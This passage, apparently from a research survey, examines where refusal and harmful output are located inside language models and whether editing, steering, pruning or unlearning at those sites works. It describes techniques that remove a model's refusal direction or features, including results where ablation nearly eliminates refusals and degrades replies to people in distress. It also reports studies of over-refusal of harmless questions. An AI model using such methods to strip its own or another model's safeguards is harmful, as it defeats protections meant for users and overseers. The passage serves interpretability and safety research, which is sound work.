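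The source layers varied a good deal. In Llama-2 70B the direction came from layer 21 of 80, or 26% of the way through, and in Qwen 72B it came from layer 62 of 80, or 78%. The researchers considered only the first 80% of layers, because a direction near the end may represent only the first word of a refusal, such as "I". The search therefore could not have found a later layer, and the one chosen for Qwen 72B was close to the limit. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which studies refusal in models that use tools, considered only layers between 35% and 85% of the way through, so the depths it reports also depend partly on the range it searched.

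Later researchers found more than one direction that affects refusal. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, summarize two of these findings. One group found several independent directions that each affect refusal. Another computed separate directions for eleven categories of refusal. Steering along any of them was about equally effective at making a model refuse, but changed how it phrased the refusal. Zhao and colleagues had also shown that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. The original result is still evidence that one direction is enough to control refusal, but several mechanisms in a model may affect that direction.

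Khindkar and Povarova looked for separate mechanisms behind the 42-layer model Gemma-2-9B-IT's refusals of harmful requests and its refusals to reveal its own instructions. At layer 20, they broke the hidden states down into thousands of features and ablated the 250 most closely tied to one kind of request.

| Features ablated at layer 20 | Harmful requests refused | Requests about itself refused |
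|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Tied to harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Tied to requests about itself | 95% | 35% |

Ablating random features changed nothing. But many of the lost refusals in the last row were deflections, in which the model avoided the question without explicitly refusing to answer it.

The researchers repeated the ablations at layers 9 and 31, this time scoring compliance from 0 to 5. Ablating the features for harmful requests raised compliance with those requests by 0.05 at layer 9, 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31. Ablating the features for requests about the model itself raised compliance with that type of request by 0.35, 0.20 and 0.20 at the same layers. The researchers take the different patterns across layers as evidence for two distinct circuits. With 10 to 20 test prompts per category, only the 0.85 and the 0.75 are clearly above zero, so the evidence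 for a second pattern is weak. The difference between 0.85 and 0.75 is far too small to show that layer 20 is a better site than layer 31.

At layer 31, ablating the features for harmful requests also made the model comply more with requests about itself, and changed its wording from "I cannot provide instructions" to "This is a dangerous request". Khindkar and Povarova suggest that this late layer has more to do with the language of refusal than with the type of request. At layer 20, they added the direction for harmful requests while the model was refusing to discuss itself. The model still refused, but it used about four times as many words about danger and harm. Random directions of the same size did not have this effect.

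### Refusing people in distress

When someone tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, refusing to engage may do harm. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested whether these refusals depend on the same direction as refusals of harmful requests. They computed the direction from general harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out any about suicide or self-harm. They took it from layer 16 of 32 in Phi-4-mini and layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

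The test used posts from an online support forum, about half of which the model had refused to answer. Removing the direction lowered Phi-4-mini's explicit refusals from 19.7% to 0.5% and Llama's from 18.6% to zero, while removing a random direction lowered them only to 17.2% and 15.2%. But the replies did not become safer. In Phi-4-mini, the share with at least one flagged problem, such as ignoring signs of distress, rose from 44.7% to 71.4%. Instructions written with clinicians reduced both refusals and problems, so a model that stops refusing still needs some other way to produce a good answer.

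In one check, Goel and colleagues followed the rule of picking the largest difference. They repeated the Phi-4-mini experiments with a direction from layer 21 because it separated harmful from harmless instructions the most. In the table, refusals include evasive and generic replies as well as explicit refusals.

| Intervention in Phi-4-mini | Direction from layer 16 | Direction from layer 21 |
|---|---|---|
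| No change | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Remove the direction at every layer | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| Small shift away from refusal at the source layer | 15.2% | 18.7% |
| Random shift of the same size there | 32.8% | 24.0% |

Removing the direction from layer 21 worked better than removing the one from layer 16. But a shift at layer 21 did only somewhat better than a random shift, while a shift at layer 16 did much better. In a separate test with the clinicians' instructions, adding half the direction raised refusals from 1% of posts to 44.5% at layer 16 and 16.5% at layer 21. Layer 21, which had the largest separation, therefore gave a good estimate of the direction but was a weaker place to apply it. The comparison favors layer 16 a little, because the researchers chose it partly for how well it predicted refusals of such posts.

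### When neighboring layers work equally well

Choosing a single best layer makes little sense if many perform the same. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, studied Qwen3.5-VL-27B, a 64-layer model that sometimes refuses a request containing a harmful statement but accepts it when the statement is turned into a question. They found seven such cases and patched hidden states from the run with the question into the run with the statement. Copying the hidden states of the 22 tokens from the punctuation mark to the end of the prompt removed the refusal in all seven cases at every layer from 51 to 55, but copying only those of the punctuation mark never removed it. They used layer 52 afterwards and confirmed it on seven new cases, but noted that other layers might also work.

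A test at all 64 layers shows why the choice hardly mattered. The researchers added "Yes" after the question, so that the message again endorsed the harmful statement, and used 13 cases that the model still did not refuse. They copied in the hidden states of the last two tokens from the run with the original statement and measured how much of the difference in the first reply token's logits this removed.

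| Layer | Share of the difference removed (median) |
|---|---|
| 1–24 | at most 3% |
| 33 | 13% |
| 37 | 40% |
| 45 | 47% |
| 48 | 60% |
| 51–60 | 87–89% |
| 64 | 100% |

Most of the increase came between layers 33 and 51, so the relevant information reached the last two tokens in those layers. It then stayed in the running sum, and patching any layer from 51 to 60 scored about equally well, whether or not that layer contributed to refusal. Choosing the layer with the highest score would have selected layer 64, where, as Xu and colleagues point out, the patch trivially removes the whole difference.

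In the same model, separability was also a poor guide to where refusal is computed. A simple classifier could tell the statement, the question and the question with "Yes" apart almost perfectly at layer 1, well before the layers where patching had any noticeable effect.

### Evidence for late layers

In *When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026), changing the hidden state in later layers reduced the number of questions that models declined much more than changing it in early layers. The researchers tested three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on harmless questions about pictures. When told to answer only if the image clearly supported an answer, the models often declined questions that they had otherwise answered. At each layer, the researchers computed the average difference in hidden states between runs in which a model declined and runs in which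 it answered, and subtracted it from the hidden state.

The intervention clearly affected behavior. On one set of questions, Qwen3-VL-8B declined 9% instead of 32%, and its correct answers rose from 63% to 81%. The comparison between layers is less clear. The researchers did not scale the subtracted vectors to a common size, and differences between hidden states tend to grow with depth, so the intervention may have changed late layers more. The cautious instruction also stays in the prompt, so later attention blocks can draw on it again after an early intervention. Either effect would make intervening at late layers look more effective, even if the models normally compute the decision to decline in much earlier layers.

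*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports effects in the late layers of a Llama model that refused harmless requests. Steering at layer 30 alone lowered the rate of these refusals from 55% to about 18%. Patching single attention heads had very little effect. The most effective heads, in layers 29 and 30, each changed 3 of 49 refusals into answers, and none of the 15 heads tested changed any of 10 refusals of harmful requests. The researchers suspect that refusal needs many parts of the model across several layers, but patching one head would also have little effect if other heads did the same job.

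### A difference score against a patching score

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, using three training methods. For each layer, they computed the average difference between hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts, divided by the typical length of a hidden state there. They also measured the effect of patching each layer. The patching effects peaked in late layers in all three models, while the differences often peaked earlier.

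They then steered two of the models toward refusal, at either the five layers with the largest differences or the five with the largest patching effects. Steering at the layers with the largest differences worked better in most comparisons. In a Gemma model trained on written reasoning about safety, it lowered the success rate of jailbreaks by 18.8 percentage points (layers 22 to 26 of 42), compared with 5.8 points at the layers picked by patching (27, 28, 37, 39 and 40). In a Gemma model trained only to imitate safe responses, the reductions were 8 and 4.6 points. The gap was larger in Qwen3-8B, at 28.2 against 10.8 points, but steering at the layers with the largest differences also ruined that model's answers to general knowledge questions, so some of the reduction may come from damage to the model's general abilities.

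This is good evidence that a difference score can find useful layers for steering. It is weaker evidence that such a score is better than causal evidence in general. Patching whole hidden states tends to favor late layers, and the length of each push was proportional to the layer's difference score. The score here is also quite unlike DINM's, since it compares prompts instead of responses, averages over 256 pairs and corrects for length.

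### Comparing the depths

Each percentage below is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. It can be off by one layer, because some studies count from 0 and others from 1. The last row shows the layers selected with DINM, which doesn't use a causal test.

| Study | Behavior | Contrast | Intervention | Model | Depth found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and Moraffah | Next word after a harmful request | Harmful and harmless prompts | Patching layers | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Peak at 82% for one pair, negative at 100% |
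| *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* | Refusing harmful requests | Harmful and harmless prompts | Removing a direction everywhere, adding it at one layer | 13 chat models | 26–78% (first 80% searched) |
| Khindkar and Povarova | Refusing harmful requests | Harmful and neutral prompts | Ablating features at one layer | Gemma-2-9B-IT | 48% and 74%, almost nothing at 21% |
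| Goel and colleagues | Refusing people who disclose suicidal thoughts | Harmful and harmless prompts | Removing, adding or shifting along a direction | Phi-4-mini | 50%, with mixed results at 66% |
| Xu and colleagues | Refusing harmful messages | Statement and question | Patching the last two tokens | Qwen3.5-VL-27B | 80–94% equally good |
| Gupta and Chakraborty | Declining harmless questions about images | Declined and answered questions | Subtracting a difference at one layer | Three vision-language models | Late, no single figure |
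| *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* | Refusing harmless requests | Not comparable | Patching heads, steering one layer | A Llama model | Late (layers 25–30) |
| Nguyen, Dras and Naseem | Resisting jailbreaks | Harmful and harmless prompts | Steering five layers at a time | Gemma-2-9B | 52–74% better than later layers |
| Wang and colleagues (DINM) | Harmful replies | Safe and unsafe responses | None | LLaMA2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B | 91% and 100% |

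Much of this spread arises because the methods test different things. Patching a whole hidden state tests whether the necessary information has arrived by that layer, so it can succeed at any layer from that point on. Steering tests where changing the hidden state changes the output, and many later layers can still respond to a change made in the middle layers. The same model could therefore form a refusal signal in the middle layers, respond best to steering there, and have its highest patching scores near the end.

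The studies seem to disagree about whether steering works well in late layers. Late layers worked well in the vision-language models and in the Llama model that refused too much, but the middle layers worked better in Gemma-2-9B. Khindkar and Povarova also found that adding a direction at layer 25 or later made Gemma's output incoherent at lower strengths than adding it at layer 20 did. The studies intervened in similar ways, so the disagreement may reflect a real difference between models or behaviors, but it may also come from the size of the push. Steering every layer of one model, with pushes proportional to the length of the hidden states and random pushes for comparison, would help distinguish these explanations.

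Most of these studies used different models from DINM, so their results can be compared with it only loosely. In all six of Ganguli and Moraffah's models, the last layer, which DINM always chose in Mistral, had a negative effect, so the late peak they found does not clearly support DINM's choices.

In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, DINM's rule usually selected layer 29 of 32, while Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from layer 14. Their search stopped at layer 25, so it could not have selected layer 29, but Raj tested every layer of the same model and found the strongest effect at almost the same depth as they did. In this model, then, the measured effects on refusal are strongest near the middle, well before the layer where hidden states usually differ most. Neither experiment tested which layers produce the harmful reply itself. Ganguli and Moraffah set out to test this but measured only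 the next word.

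## Do localization and editing point to the same place?

DINM finds a layer and edits it, on the assumption that the place where a model computes a behavior is also the best place to change it. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption for facts, which they located with causal tracing. Causal tracing gives better evidence of what a model uses than a difference in hidden states does.

### Testing one fact at a time

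Meng and colleagues had compared averages across many facts. Causal tracing had its largest effects in early and middle MLP layers, and editing with ROME worked well there. But these averages could match even if tracing a particular fact didn't help with editing it.

To check this, Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights, completed correctly. ROME normally edits layer 6 of this model, but for many of the facts the tracing effect peaked in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, editing layer 6 with ROME should work less well for those facts.

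They used ROME to replace each true answer with a false one, repeating the edit separately at nine layers. Their main measure of success was

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}(\text{false answer}) - P_{\text{original}}(\text{false answer})}{1 - P_{\text{original}}(\text{false answer})}$$

If an edit raises the false answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the increase is 0.6 out of a possible 0.8, so the score is 0.75. For each fact and layer, they compared this score with the share of the lost probability that tracing restored at that layer.

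At layer 6, the correlation was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues found that which layer they edited explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% probably comes from ROME's failure at the last layer. ROME changes what an MLP block adds at the subject's last token, and after the final layer no attention block remains to carry that change to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the answer.

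Tracing also added little to the prediction of other measures, even though the choice of layer left more of their variation unexplained. For the score that measures whether an edit carries over to paraphrases of the prompt, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. Hase and colleagues also looked separately at 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where tracing should be most useful. For these facts, it added 0.2 points to the prediction of the rewrite score. The conclusion also held for a second model, a second dataset and a localization method that sets activations to zero.

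### Five ways to edit a fact

One possible reason tracing didn't help is that editing writes in a new false answer, while tracing looks for the true one the model already stores. Hase and colleagues therefore tried five editing problems, some much closer to what tracing does. In their example, the prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" and the correct answer is "Spain".

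They used four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT (a related method that spreads its change over several layers), ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, and ordinary fine-tuning of five layers. The ranges below cover all four.

| Editing problem | Goal in the example | Variation explained by the layer | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" more likely | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 points |
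| Tracing reversal | Make the answer from the noised run more likely | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely when noise hides the university's name | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 points |

Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which uses the same noised input and the same target as tracing. It helped less with fact amplification, which has the same target but no noise, so Hase and colleagues attribute the difference to the noise. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than following the tracing results, and fact forcing has little practical use.

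Fact erasure is the closest of the five to making a model safer. Tracing added at most 0.3 points there, even though erasure is where one would most expect a fact's location to matter.

### Overriding what other layers add

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can work at a layer that doesn't hold the fact because the edit overrides what the other layers contribute. They summarize this hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

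The running sum makes this plausible. Suppose layers 5 to 9 together add 3 units in favor of "Spain". An edit at layer 15 that adds 10 units in favor of "Sweden" will change the answer, even though the earlier layers still do what they did before.

Hase and colleagues note that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model. This is a difficulty for their hypothesis because it suggests that each layer needs particular information to arrive at a particular depth. They leave the problem for later work. An edit may avoid it because, unlike a swapped layer, an edit can be optimized to produce whatever the following layers need.

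*Does Localization Inform Editing?* argues that causal tracing shows where hidden states carry a fact, and that the best place to intervene is a separate question. It doesn't conclude that tracing is useless, because tracing drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. The evidence comes from short English prompts and two models with at most 6 billion weights, so the results may not extend to harmful text, which is longer and can take many forms.

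### Tracing and editing toxic text

The closest test on harmful text comes from Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*. They used GPT-2 XL and 1,298 prompts that looked fairly innocuous but tended to produce toxic continuations. Since these prompts had no subject in the usual sense, they added noise to whichever phrase an automatic classifier rated most toxic. They measured how far restoring clean values recovered the first token of the toxic continuation. For most prompts, the effect was largest in the first six layers.

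They used MEMIT to replace the toxic continuation with a fixed refusal, editing either the layers tracing identified or layers chosen at random. The next table shows the results of editing several layers at once. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 rated coherence for about 100 of the prompts.

| Edited layers | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on the prompts | Coherence |
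|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.86% | 78.2 | – |
| Identified by tracing | 53.42% | 105.6 | 3.29 |
| Random, from the first 15 | 37.37% | 133.0 | 3.19 |
| Random, from the whole model | 28.61% | 106.1 | 2.73 |

Das and colleagues found that editing layers chosen at random from the whole model removed far more toxicity than editing the traced layers, at almost the same perplexity. Random layers also did better when they edited only one layer, and when they used the first word of a harmless continuation as the target instead of a refusal.

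However, the perplexity figures measure how well the edited model predicts the prompts, not the quality of what it writes. In an example from the appendix, the model edited at random layers repeated "provocative prompts", a phrase from the refusal, until the text made no sense. The model edited at the traced layers wrote a fluent paragraph about a video game. Some of the advantage of random layers is therefore pseudo-detoxification, but we can't tell how much because the study doesn't count incoherent replies.

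Editing random layers from the first 15 is a fairer comparison. It produced much less toxic text than editing the traced layers, and the text was almost as coherent, but perplexity rose considerably. Tracing may have found layers that are safer to edit, even though editing them reduced toxicity less.

Das and colleagues also tried deletion, which makes the toxic token less likely without supplying a replacement. On about 100 prompts, deletion at the traced layers left 22.25% of continuations toxic, compared with 19.41% at random early layers. Deletion at the traced layers produced more coherent text (3.82 against 3.69) with lower perplexity (102 against 126). They conclude that tracing is more informative for deletion than for editing. The evidence for this is weak, because ordinary edits at the traced layers also gave lower perplexity and slightly better coherence. They tested the model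 only on the prompts they had used to change it, so we don't know whether either kind of change carries over to new prompts.

### Where localization made edits last

Hase et al. and Das et al. judged edits mainly by the model's next output. But an edit can change the output without removing the underlying knowledge, and a different question or a little more training could then recover it. This is a central concern in research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model.

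In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found that localization can make edits much more durable. They argue that methods like causal tracing tend to identify the parts of a model that turn a retrieved fact into an answer, and that changing those parts leaves the fact available to other parts. They looked instead for the MLP layers that retrieve the fact.

One of their tests, run on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, used athletes and the sports they play. They trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the hidden states at each layer, and selected the layers where accuracy rose rapidly. They then fine-tuned only the MLP blocks in those layers to make the models give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they made the same change at sites found by causal tracing, at random sites with the same number of weights, and across the whole model.

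The edits at the retrieval layers held up better in several ways:

- When the researchers asked about the athletes in a multiple-choice format, these edits beat the others by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new answer.
- They retrained the edited models on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers after edits at traced sites, but only about 20% after edits at the retrieval layers.
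- After edits at traced sites, probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers.

Like DINM, this method starts by observing hidden states, but it looks for a rapid rise in probe accuracy rather than the largest difference. A rapid rise suggests that the layers in that range are adding the information, while a maximum also reflects everything that earlier layers added. The rise is only a correlation, but the durability of the edits gives some support to this interpretation.

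The advantage largely disappeared when the researchers changed the sport of every athlete in one sport at once, as most sites then did about equally well. Retraining was informative in only one of their tasks. In the others, the original answers came back too easily or hardly at all, wherever the edit had been. Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, because edits at the sites it found were often no better than fine-tuning the whole model.

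Two other studies also favor localization. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) located weight vectors that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, but ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made the models less susceptible to adversarial attacks. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports that, in models that handle both images and text, the MLP layers it located were important for selectively forgetting an identity. It combined causal tracing with tests on the weights because it distinguishes being involved in a behavior from storing information that can be edited.

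### Planting knowledge in known weights

Nobody knows for certain where a model stores what it learned in ordinary training, so when localized editing fails, the localization might just have been wrong. Some researchers avoid this problem by putting knowledge into weights they choose.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 7 and 8 billion weights on questions about fictitious authors. When training on the authors that the models would later have to forget, they updated only a random 10% of the vectors that MLP blocks use to build their output. They then tried to remove this knowledge by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

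Knowing the true location made no measurable difference. The researchers compared the true location with a random one, using four unlearning methods, two models and two measures of the balance between forgetting and retaining knowledge. None of the 16 differences was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). In one typical comparison, the true location scored 0.619 and the random one 0.625. Each result comes from only five runs, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely.

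Lee and colleagues also tested three published localization methods on knowledge that they had not confined to particular weights. All three did worse than random vectors on both models.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) report results in *LACUNA* that seem to suggest the opposite. They planted personal details of fictitious people in randomly scattered weights, then checked whether unlearning methods changed those weights. Three existing methods scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of them, SimNPO, still suppressed the details very effectively.

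The researchers then gave a simple unlearning method the true location, and it scored about 0.91. To see whether the forgotten details would come back, they trained each model further on other people's details and questioned it repeatedly. Fewer email addresses resurfaced with the method given the true location than with any other, but SimNPO did equally well on phone numbers and driver's licenses.

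Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. But the informed method also used a different loss from the others, and they don't report testing that loss on the same number of random weights, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the location. Lee and colleagues ran that control but didn't try to restore the knowledge. Guo and colleagues did both, but had to infer where the facts were. An experiment with planted knowledge, random controls and an attempt to restore the knowledge would do much to settle the question.

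*Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also planted facts in known places, and a localization score identified those places almost perfectly (0.981 on the same scale). But the place that held a fact was the better place to unlearn it for only 17 of 36 facts, about what chance would predict. Training small matrices added alongside the original weights worked better for 35 of the 36, almost regardless of where the fact was stored. This resembles the result for GPT-J, where some layers were easier to edit whichever fact was involved.

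The best site to edit can also depend on the loss. When Qian and colleagues selected the same number of weights for each of two unlearning objectives, the two sets shared only about a quarter of their weights. They therefore rank weights by the predicted effect of the actual update, including its side effects. On one dataset, their full method, which can also revise the selection during training, had a higher average score than other selection methods in 19 of 20 comparisons, though several differences were close to zero.

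### When does the location matter?

Localization looked most useful when researchers wanted to remove specific facts and checked whether those facts stayed removed, and least useful when success only meant that the model's output had changed. We would expect this if edits in many places can override a computation. Overriding it can change the output, but the original information stays in the model and may reappear.

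The type of knowledge may matter too. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used patching to find 800 weight matrices in Mistral-7B important for a task, and fine-tuned only those. On arithmetic, this worked better than fine-tuning everything, but no better than fine-tuning 800 random matrices with the same mix of attention and MLP. They argue that fine-tuning itself moves the computation to other parts of the model, especially in attention, so the locations found beforehand become outdated.

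The researchers expected localization to be more useful for factual knowledge, which depends more on MLP blocks. When they made a model unlearn facts about biology, the forgetting score was 0.736 using the located parts and 0.716 using random parts. For a pattern-copying task that depends on attention, the scores were 0.955 and 0.952. The advantage was larger for facts, as they predicted, but at 0.02 it was still small.

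DINM is more like the cases where localization mattered little. Its benchmark tests replies to new questions and attack prompts, but not whether a little retraining would restore the harmful replies. Guo and colleagues found that the choice of site made a large difference when they tested retraining.

### From a successful edit back to a location

Researchers also reason from editing to localization. If editing a site changes a behavior in the expected way, they take this as evidence that the model computes the behavior there. Wang and Veitch show that this inference can be badly wrong.

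The study started from an existing method for making Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, more truthful. The method trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. As the model writes, the method adds to each selected head's activations the average difference between that head's activations on true and false answers.

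Wang and Veitch compared these 16 heads with 16 random sets of the same size. They scored answers for both truthfulness and informativeness, so that a model couldn't do well by avoiding the question. The probed heads did much better than the random sets ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), which often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standards, this is strong evidence that the 16 heads have a special role in truthfulness.

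They then replaced the simple edit with an optimized one. Within one layer, the two edits change the hidden state $h$ as follows:

$$\text{simple:}\quad h + \alpha \sum_{j \in S} W_j \theta_j \qquad\qquad \text{optimized:}\quad h + (a \cdot o) \sum_{j \in S} W_j b_j$$

Here $S$ is the set of edited heads in that layer, and $W_j$ is the matrix through which head $j$ adds to the hidden state. In the simple edit, $\theta_j$ comes from the average difference at that head, and $\alpha$ is a fixed strength. In the optimized edit, training sets the vectors $a$ and $b_j$ to make true answers more likely than false ones. The strength then depends on $o$, the current outputs of the layer's heads, so training determines when the edit is applied as well as what it adds.

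Applying the optimized edit to the 16 probed heads made the model about as truthful as training all the heads did. But so did applying it to random heads, including the same sets that had failed under the simple edit.

Sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behavior, so Wang and Veitch also edited single heads. Of 24 heads chosen at random, 5 worked as well as training all of them, and none of the 5 had high probing accuracy. So no single head could be *the* location of truthfulness. When several parts are equivalent, localization methods may not select the same ones each time. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) repeated its causal search for the modules behind a capability, changing only the random seed, and the selected sets overlapped by about 0.65 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper attributes some of the variation to neighboring modules with similar influence.

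The single-head result shows that an effective head doesn't need high probing accuracy, but it doesn't rule out that high accuracy helps. Nineteen of the 24 heads did not match full training, so the choice of head still mattered, and a random sample of 24 would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 16 probed heads. As the formula shows, the strength of an edit to one head can also depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so the edit may rely on a truthfulness signal from a neighboring head.

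The probed heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only compares the probabilities of given answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be more closely connected to what the model "knows" than to what it writes, but caution that this isn't rigorous evidence.

### Why the simple edit misled

The simple edit favored the probed heads because the same activations were used to select the heads and to compute the vectors to add. Wang and Veitch point out that where a probe is inaccurate, the estimated vector may be very noisy, and adding it may fail for that reason alone.

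A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two heads each output 128 numbers, and at both heads the average outputs for true and false answers differ by a vector of length 1. Each number typically varies by 0.5 around its average at head A, and by 10 at head B. With 1,000 true and 1,000 false answers, the estimated vector would have a cosine similarity to the correct one of about 0.97 at A, but only about 0.19 at B. A probe would also be much more accurate at A. The simple edit would therefore work well at A and poorly at B, even if adding the correct vector worked equally well at both.

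Many of the steering experiments discussed earlier have the same weakness, because they add an average difference at the layer where they computed it.

DINM differs in that it builds its edit by gradient descent, but it uses the same learning rate and number of steps at every layer, which can also favor one layer over another. Suppose an edit at layer A makes 95% of replies safe at a low learning rate but turns the model's output into gibberish at a high one, while an edit at layer B makes 75% safe at the low rate and 95% at the high one. The choice of learning rate then determines which layer looks better. This may explain Mistral's large drop at a random layer.

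Hase and colleagues also tuned their editing methods only at layer 6 of GPT-J, then used the same settings at the other layers. Some of the variation they attribute to the choice of layer may therefore come from the settings. This matters less for their main conclusion, because they also compared different facts at the same layer, and tracing was almost no help there either.

### Can an optimized edit show anything about the original computation?

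One could object that Wang and Veitch's optimized edits are too powerful. Training can install a new behavior almost anywhere, so success at a random head is little evidence of how the unedited model produces truthful answers. For example, in the invented model that computes refusal in layers 10 and 20, an edit at layer 25 could produce refusals without changing the original mechanism.

So the result for the random heads doesn't prove that the 16 probed heads have no special role. But the same objection applies to edits at the probed heads, because if training can install truthfulness almost anywhere, installing it at those heads isn't evidence that it was there before. Similarly, safer replies after DINM edits the "toxic layer" don't show that the layer was the source of the toxic replies. Evidence of what a head or layer did before the edit has to come from the original model, for example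 from patching or ablation.

The objection also doesn't help someone who only wants to choose an edit site, because a site that works no better than a random one has no advantage for editing, whatever its role in the original computation. Monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads is more demanding, because it requires knowing that the behavior can't change without them. Wang and Veitch's results suggest that it can.

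Limiting the size of an edit may make it more informative. If one site needs a much smaller change than others to produce the same effect, the edit probably uses something already there. Guo and colleagues did a version of this by setting weights to zero instead of retraining them, and comparing sites with the same number of zeroed weights. Forgetting was still more robust when they edited the layers that retrieve facts. Zeroing can't write new values into the weights, so this result is harder to explain as a new behavior installed on top of the old one.

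### What a fair test of DINM's rule would need

A fair test would tune the edit separately for each layer. With 32 layers and five learning rates, this would take 160 edits per example, which is feasible because each edit has only ten steps. The best setting for a layer should be the one that makes replies safe without making them repetitive or damaging answers to harmless requests. The prompts used for tuning should differ from those used for the final comparison. Wang and Veitch similarly adjusted the learning rate, using $10^{-4}$ for all heads, $5 \times 10^{-4}$ for 16 heads and $2 \times 10^{-3}$ for one.

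The test would also need enough random sites to show how well editing works at a typical site. When the candidates are whole layers, researchers can test all of them. For heads or individual weights, they would need many random sets of the same size as the selected set, and should report how much the results vary between sets.

Finally, edits should work better at layers with higher divergence scores, across the whole range of layers. If only the highest-scoring layer gives better edits, it may be a good edit site for some other reason, such as being close to the output. Edits at the same layer should also work better on examples with higher scores, as Hase and colleagues required of causal tracing. DINM always chose the last layer in Mistral, so comparing the hidden states for each case is worthwhile there only if the size of the difference predicts which edits will succeed.

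## Does harmful output depend on a small set of weights?

DINM edits an entire MLP matrix. In LLaMA2-7B, that matrix has 4,096 × 11,008 entries, or about 45 million weights, roughly 0.7% of the model. Orgad and colleagues impaired harmful replies by setting only about 0.0005% of a model's weights to zero, which would be about 40,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. DINM chooses where to edit using a divergence score, which measures how much two runs differ. Orgad and colleagues chose weights by estimating how much each one contributes to harmful text.

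### Scoring a weight by its effect

The method starts from harmful text that the model itself produces. The researchers disabled refusal in a copy of each model and recorded its replies to 412 harmful requests. They then computed a loss that is low when the original model gives such a reply a high probability. A weight's score is its value times the gradient of that loss:

$$s(w) = w \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{harmful reply} \mid \text{request})$$

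Setting $w$ to zero changes it by $-w$, so the loss changes by about $-s(w)$. Removing a weight with a negative score therefore raises the loss and makes the harmful reply less likely, while removing one with a positive score makes the harmful reply more likely. Earlier pruning methods ignored the sign and would have removed both kinds of weight.

A weight that helps the model write any numbered list will also help it write a list of criminal instructions. To avoid removing such weights, the researchers also computed scores on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, this time ignoring the sign. They pruned only the weights that ranked near the top for harmful replies but not for ordinary ones.

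Four invented weights show how the selection works.

| Weight | Value | Gradient on harmful replies | Score | Importance for ordinary tasks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.10 | 0.01 | Prune |
| B | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.12 | 0.01 | Keep, because it works against harmful replies |
| C | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.40 | 0.30 | Keep, because ordinary tasks need it |
| D | 2.0 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.01 | Keep, because its effect is too small |

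Removing weight A would raise the loss by about 0.10 and make the harmful reply about 10% less likely. Weight D is four times as large as A but hardly matters. If the ranking ignored the sign, B would be above A.

Like attribution patching, this score assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate, and it estimates the effect of one weight at a time. The score is used only to select the weights, and the evidence comes from removing them together and testing the model.

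### How much harmful output did pruning remove?

An automatic classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1. A reply scores high only if it complies with the request and gives specific, relevant information, so a vague or garbled reply scores low. The table shows the average score for the chat versions of three models before and after pruning.

| Class of attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
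|---|---|---|---|
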